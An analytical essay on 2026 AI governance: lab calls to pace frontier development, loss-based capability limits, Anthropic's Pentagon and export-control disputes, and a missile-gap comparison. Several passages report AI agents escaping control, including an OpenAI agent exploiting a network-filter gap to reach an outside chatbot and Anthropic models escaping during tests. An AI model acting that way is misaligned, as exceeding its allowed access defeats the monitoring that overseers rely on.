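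A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, counted 1,324 signatures by August 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the signatories.

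The statement committed nobody to slowing down. OpenAI endorsed it in equally conditional terms, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A company risked little by supporting the statement. The employees risked slightly more, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, and some of them were therefore asking for tools that might one day make them poorer.

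### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

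He proposed three steps, none of which would stop training altogether:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

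The first step bound only Anthropic, through the company's own promise, and the other steps bound no one. Puel writes that no AI developer had previously committed to such measures without waiting for the others, but calls the measures modest.

In making his case for evaluators, Amodei admits that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside access has not entirely solved that problem. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic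 in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, an explanation consistent with either wanting to slow the field or guarding trade secrets. Readers are still better off than before, because METR was free to tell them how much was missing.

Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay on the day it appeared, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also supported it. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman favored safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said pacing did not mean an end to innovation. He also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. Amodei's second step carries that risk, because the existing developers would agree on limits among themselves.

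### The leaked bill and the second essay

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare what a company tells the public with what it asks of legislators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

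The advocates had a good case on the power to block models. Amodei's own example in September was a botnet that might become possible in six to 12 months. A court could easily decide that a danger so far off was not imminent.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) asks for more than the draft did. It proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

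On state laws he took nearly the opposite line from the draft. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and often criticizes the developers for doing too little about safety, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). OpenAI had asked for relief on both in 2025.

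The criticism in October may have changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic may also be proposing less to Congress than to its readers, perhaps because a modest bill is easier to pass. The essay isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't commit the company to any particular text. The rewritten draft will be better evidence if it becomes public.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

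OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable AI may become, which requires a way to measure capability. On November 22 Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each step in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next and average this over the passage. This average is called the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and is lower when the model predicts better.

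Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest GPT-6 models, according to the Chinese technology article *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a model at 0.8 is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2. Although that improvement seems small, Pachocki says that at about 0.76, models began solving one challenging mathematical problem after another without special training on them. He thinks new abilities nobody can foresee may appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

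Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal does not yet bind OpenAI to anything because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

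Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His main objection was that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and developers could get around it by doing more reinforcement learning. He also thought the measure was easy to game.

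These are good objections, and loss is also hard to compare across developers. Pachocki measured it on OpenAI's own code, which rivals can't test their models on, and developers use different training data. The choice of measure has commercial consequences too, because a limit on loss would restrict a developer less if it gets more of its models' ability from reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know which of the two companies relies more on reinforcement learning.

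A limit on compute might not work any better. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote at about the same time that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations as its threshold, so a similar legal limit could miss some of the world's most capable models.

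### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants the US to negotiate with China about safety while still denying it chips. In the second essay, his third step is to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz names three bills that he asks Congress to pass: the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. All three fit the advice Anthropic gave in May.

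But the reasoning around the controls has changed. In May Anthropic described the country's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", and expected cooperation on safety to follow from a long lead. By September Amodei wanted talks to begin while the lead was still short. His basic fear was the same, and he wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

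Amodei needs both parts because the American lead over China is probably six to nine months. He says that spending an extra year or two making models safer before they become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. But if American developers alone took an extra year, Chinese ones could overtake them.

That might not happen if China also agrees to slow down, or if export controls start to work much better than they have so far. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese developers with weaker models to distill. Amodei says that a coordinated strategy would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is believable for a delay of a few months, but much less so for two years unless China slows down too.

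China has less reason to like the plan, because the US would be asking it to accept limits on its models while keeping it short of the chips it needs to reach those limits. Jeffrey Ding's warning that harsher chip controls would make cooperation harder matters more now that Amodei is proposing cooperation. Washington could trade away the controls in a negotiation, but "holding the line" suggests that Amodei would not.

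### How Washington and Beijing responded

Two days after the September essay, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But on September 29 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei says the Accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. The audits may reveal a good deal, but companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones. None of these measures limits how fast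 a company may develop AI. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The US and China also agreed in September, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote. If a swarm of AI agents escaped onto the internet, a quick warning could be very valuable and could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. However, the hotline would not slow AI development, and each government would still decide what to report.

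In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

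The *Qiushi* essay is fairly weak evidence against the view Amodei held in January, that autocracies would keep racing whatever democracies did. China gave up nothing by publishing it, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leading country to hold back. But American companies have often told Washington that China would never consider slowing down, and officials who believed them should now be less sure.

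### What the companies gave up

Amodei says Anthropic need not lose its commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, so his call for one hardly goes against the company's interests. The steps companies took on their own are better evidence of whether they will act against their interests.

| Step | What it cost | Why the cost may be smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused frontier training after the July breach and moved resources to safety | Time and research staff | It had just lost control of its agents and had to find out why |
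| OpenAI paused again in September and abandoned a training run | Time, and the compute already spent | Sales of ChatGPT and access for businesses continued |
| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability | Slower work on products | It was responding to escapes by its own models during tests |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Perhaps a later product | Outsiders can't check the original schedule |
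| Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models | Sales | It can still use the models itself |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier for research on better models | Two weeks of faster research each time | The rule is experimental, and the wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law |
| Both companies published their loss figures | A look at their progress for competitors | Each gained the same look at the other |

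*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported OpenAI's first pause. The second pause is the most persuasive entry in the table. On September 20, an agent working on a search task exploited a gap in OpenAI's network filters to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company judged the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but still stopped training, evaluating and running its newest models with tools, and said it would never resume the training run involved, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also had commercial reasons to be careful, because businesses won't buy agents that they expect to break into other companies, but a company that cared only about its next product would probably have repaired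 the filter and carried on.

Anthropic's six-week delay moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. It was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and he called it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Six weeks is between 15% and 23% of a six-to-nine-month lead over China. If Anthropic really would have started in November, the delay was a real sacrifice, even though better protection against theft also serves the company's owners.

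*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause that is harder to count as slowing down. Kaplan's figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Some of that work must have begun before Amodei's September essay, and he never promised to stop training. Even so, Anthropic's best model got much better in the two months after he called for a slower pace. Holding a model back also protects Anthropic's lead, because its own researchers benefit from the model while rivals can't use it or distill it.

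Anthropic's warnings have not obviously hurt it in financial markets. It wasn't yet listed when AI stocks fell in September, and its offering two months later went ahead at a very high valuation, though investors might have paid more without the warnings. Publishing the September essay shortly before a share sale was risky and deserves some credit. But Amodei revealed the training delay 12 days after the company had priced its shares, when bad news could no longer reduce what it raised. OpenAI's delayed listing would be a larger sacrifice if safety was the main reason for it.

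### What the companies could gain

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei had already denied the charge in September, when he wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even though critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" and capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". The content of the November plan is stronger evidence than his denial, because a company trying to capture its regulator would hardly invite 50 states to pass stricter laws or insist on remaining open to lawsuits. The leaked draft fits Sacks's description better because it includes a preemption clause.

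Stricter rules could still keep smaller competitors out. If McCandlish is right that single training runs need less compute than people suppose, entering the market is also cheaper than it looks, and the cost of regulation would be a larger part of a newcomer's budget. (Research and failed experiments take much more compute than the final run, so the barrier is already high.)

Developers of open-weight models would have particular trouble with any rule requiring them to monitor their models in use, because they can't see what happens on other people's computers. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July open letter defending open-source AI. Three days after the letter, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though he wanted a crackdown on distillation.

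The proposals are less likely to freeze the current ranking of American developers. Under OpenAI's plan, the leader would reach a limit first and have to wait while others caught up. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company in fourth place could ignore it. Both rules would tend to shrink the leader's advantage, which makes them somewhat more credible coming from the two companies in front. The same is not true of the lead over Chinese developers, because export controls would hold them back whether or not they had reached a limit.

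The developers might benefit most from permission to coordinate. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. An agreement could solve this, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Developers that could lawfully agree to delay new models might also spend less on compute and charge more for the models they already have. Lower spending could help OpenAI, which has heavy losses, as long as investors didn't lose faith in its growth. A government could reduce the danger of collusion by setting the limits itself, instead of letting the companies negotiate them in private.

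Skeptics described by 苏 suspected that OpenAI wanted common limits in order to buy time. OpenAI had halted its own training two months earlier, so it stood to gain if its competitors had to stop too. OpenAI makes a similar argument in more favorable terms, saying that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. Its decision to publish the loss figures is some evidence against the suspicion. Pachocki admitted that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that this was a real disadvantage.

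Safety advocates worry less about the companies' profits from regulation than about the racing that would continue under it. Mowshowitz supports much of the November plan but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He objects to the "race to the top", Amodei's theory that a leading company can pull the others toward safer practices. To lead, Anthropic has to build ever more capable models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and he says in a footnote that the strategy would still work, though less powerfully, if Anthropic were not in the lead. He doesn't estimate how much less, so it's hard to know whether the extra influence from leading justifies the extra speed. Anthropic's business depends heavily on the conclusion that it does.

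## When the US government restricted AI companies on security grounds

Before Amodei asked Congress to give the government new powers over AI developers, officials had already used existing powers against his company. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and the administration reportedly later restricted an OpenAI model. Both companies had long told US officials that AI was vital to national security, and officials who believed this had a reason to want control over it.

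### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it couldn't check whether the Pentagon followed these limits. Despite the limits, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

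That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Amodei explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to American defense, but that today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would therefore not have prevented the surveillance he feared.

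Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how its product was used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a critical supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave an example, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

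Michael had a good reason to reject that arrangement, because no commander should have to wait for a vendor to answer the phone. But the Pentagon could have bought AI from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

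On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower. Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

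### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael. Two days after he signed it, he emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

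The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this person needs no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, so it could build its limits into the next one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing terms the government disliked.

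The two rulings can both stand because the laws define the risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The judges disagreed, however, about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's speech, whereas the appeals court thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The timing supports Lin, because the limits had been in place for two years and the Pentagon called them a security risk only after the dispute became public. But Anthropic had also campaigned for AI regulation for years without punishment, which supports the appeals court.

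Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

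| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it restricted | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | February 27 | All federal use of Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the older procurement law | March 3 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin set it aside |
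| Exclusion under the 2018 law | March 3 | Claude in Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force; rehearing request pending |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | June 12 | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national | Reversed for Fable 5 by July 1; eased for Mythos 5 |
| Reported restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | By July 1 | Public release, according to critics | Terms unpublished; OpenAI has since released newer models |

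### The agreement OpenAI reached

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits Anthropic wanted and adds one on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

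OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for testing and verification, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The Pentagon could argue that the phrase means whatever its policy is at the time.

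On March 2, the two sides strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had used such purchases as his main example four days earlier. Agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept a written limit on at least some surveillance that might otherwise be lawful, so its refusal of Anthropic's limit is harder to explain by principle alone.

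OpenAI also relies on technical control. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety systems, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. This gives it more power over a model in use than Anthropic had. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. If the Pentagon's main worry had been a supplier's technical access, it should have been more worried about OpenAI's arrangement. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had accepted the Pentagon's contract terms.

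OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Henderson's dissent suggests that this right may give OpenAI less protection than it appears to. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The agreement helped OpenAI commercially just as its rival Anthropic lost a customer. Even so, OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. These statements went against both companies' narrow interests, since a weaker Anthropic would have helped them, but all AI developers benefit if the government can't easily blacklist one of them.

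### How Claude's importance became an argument against Anthropic

In his February statement, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and boasted that the Pentagon used Claude for mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. He meant this as a reason to keep Anthropic as a supplier. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act relied on the same premise, because the more the military needs a product, the less it can let a private company control its use.

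Judges were receptive to this argument too. On April 8 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court would probably have been less cautious about intervening if it had thought Claude was an ordinary office program.

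Anthropic's warnings about unreliable models were also useful to the Pentagon. Amodei said such models couldn't be trusted with autonomous weapons. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might drift or contain hidden biases, and concluded that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only grounds for the restriction.

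The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using it. Two months later, the administration decided that Mythos was too dangerous for foreigners to use.

### Export restrictions on frontier models

On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such letters let the department require a license from a particular company without issuing a new public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic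 couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government did not publish the letter, so the public learned of its contents mainly from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the stated concern was a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around the models' safeguards against hacking. They describe the letter as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it.

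The Commerce Department had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by July 1, less than three weeks after it began. It also allowed Anthropic to give specific trusted partners access to Mythos. Anthropic now sells a newer version of Fable to the public, but the legal question remains open. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export law traditionally assumes an item moves from one country to another, but a frontier model usually stays on American servers while foreigners send it questions.

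Much less is known about OpenAI's case. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on July 1 that the administration had extended the restrictions to GPT-5.6, but they gave no terms, and HSF Kramer referred only to reports that officials were intervening in a release. The restriction may have been a formal license requirement like Anthropic's, or pressure connected with the voluntary review of new models that Trump had ordered on June 2. OpenAI had offered such voluntary cooperation in 2025, along with its argument about the race with China. An official who accepted that argument could easily conclude that the government should see OpenAI's best model before foreigners did.

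Anthropic had made an even more direct argument when it asked the Senate to consider keeping American frontier models from Chinese companies. The June letter applied similar reasoning to all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and some of Anthropic's own engineers. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American developers are foreign-born, although some will have become American citizens.

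Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the ban not to rely on American AI. The day after the ban, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised its borderless access. They call the release a response to the ban, but Z.ai must have built the model well before then, so the ban could have affected only its timing and marketing. The worry about trust is still reasonable, since a foreign business had just lost its supplier in an evening. Nvidia had made much the same argument against controls on its chips.

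### Did Anthropic want controls only for others?

Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, accused Amodei of "rules for thee, but not for me" in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had spent months lobbying for export controls on Nvidia's chips and then complained when the government controlled Anthropic's own product. He also blamed Anthropic's warnings for the restrictions on OpenAI. He quoted a Trump administration official who had told Politico that a company can't say its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out of it.

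Amodei's best answer is an essay he published in June, days before the Commerce Department's letter. In it he endorsed binding tests before a model's release and a government power to block unsafe models, rules that would apply to Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the case when they write that the administration then used "exactly that authority" against the company. One can consistently support testing before release and object to the letter, because the Commerce Department acted on models that customers were already using, published no test results, and sorted people by nationality, which has little to do with whether a safeguard works.

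Anthropic can also point to its own ban on Chinese-owned customers, as Amodei did in February.

The charge is stronger when it concerns how many countries the controls cover. Anthropic now seems justified in distinguishing Chinese companies from those in the rest of the world. But in 2025 it wanted the government to keep and tighten the diffusion rule, which covered most countries. A chipmaker could fairly complain that Anthropic accepted worldwide restrictions when they applied to other companies' products.

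Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required the government to go to court before blocking a model. The Commerce Department had faced no such requirement in June, and it is reasonable to suspect that this experience influenced the draft. The requirement would protect every developer equally, so it isn't a special exemption, but it suggests that Anthropic became more interested in limiting government power after the government had used that power against it.

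### What the costs reveal about motives

These episodes are evidence that security claims are not just salesmanship. A company that talked about national security only to win contracts would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic's competitor did. Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had told Amodei two days earlier what many of the consequences would be.

Anthropic described the financial harm differently to its customers and to the court. On March 5 Amodei assured customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. In court, Anthropic said the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both statements could be true, since the court estimate assumed a wider ban and a few large customers can provide much of a company's revenue, though each suited its audience. The loss Anthropic feared was very large for a company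 of its size at the time, but Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, and Anthropic's sales kept growing fast.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cared about its two limits. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China, because accepting the Pentagon's terms would have been at least as consistent with those claims. Michael also accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity. A public stand against surveillance may well have attracted some customers and staff, though nobody has published figures.

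Anthropic may have misjudged the government. Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, and Amodei noted that no American company had ever received the designation, so he could have taken the threats for a bluff. The official quoted by Politico favored this explanation and called Anthropic's leaders "politically naive". The company may instead have foreseen trouble and judged that contracts and influence were worth it. After the designation, Amodei offered the Pentagon Claude at nominal cost during the transition, and Anthropic later gave government partners access to Mythos. These actions are consistent with seeking influence, but also with a sincere belief that the military needed its models.

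The best evidence would be internal documents from before February. If Anthropic's board discussed the chance that the government would seize on the company's warnings, and the company published them anyway, it accepted the risk. If nobody raised the possibility, naivety is more likely. Amodei's leaked memo to staff of February 27 blamed the company's treatment on its support for regulation and its refusal to give up its limits, but it can't settle the question because he wrote it hours after the punishment. The warning about political backlash in Anthropic's November share filing has the same problem, since it came even later.

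Anthropic's behavior afterward is more informative. Amodei spent the fall asking for a government power to block risky training, which would reach further into Anthropic's business than the June letter did. A company that had blundered into government control should have become quieter about the dangers of its products. But the earlier restrictions had done little lasting damage to Anthropic's sales by then, so Amodei had not learned that such warnings were expensive. His persistence would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had been losing customers at the time.

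Anthropic's private requests to the Commerce Department in June would show whether it sought relief for itself or better rules for everyone. It would also help to know how officials treat a developer that has an equally capable model but says little about national security. If they restrict that model too, Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims probably hurt them less than Decker thinks, because the government was reacting to what the models could do.

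## Defense contractors, think tanks and official commissions

Defense contractors have an older and larger stake in national security policy than AI companies do, but they seldom publish strategy papers under their own names. Senators, military officers, research institutes and official commissions have made many of the arguments that help contractors sell weapons. Sometimes a contractor funded the argument or one of its employees helped make it. Such links are harder to spot than Anthropic's name on a policy paper, but they are also easy to exaggerate, because a critic can connect almost anyone who favors a strong military to some contractor.

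### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. They were wrong. The government has since declassified its estimates, so readers can compare what each party claimed with what it stood to gain.

The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational missiles as early as mid-1960 to mid-1961, according to a 1968 review in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970).

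*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force intelligence had predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on Soviet planes and found that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, Air Force analysts essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

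The Air Force had an obvious interest in a high estimate, since a large Soviet force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the defense budget for the Air Force. CIA analysts also accepted the 1957 estimate, although their agency did not buy missiles. They shared the Air Force's assumption that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American bases as soon as possible, and they had very little evidence against it.

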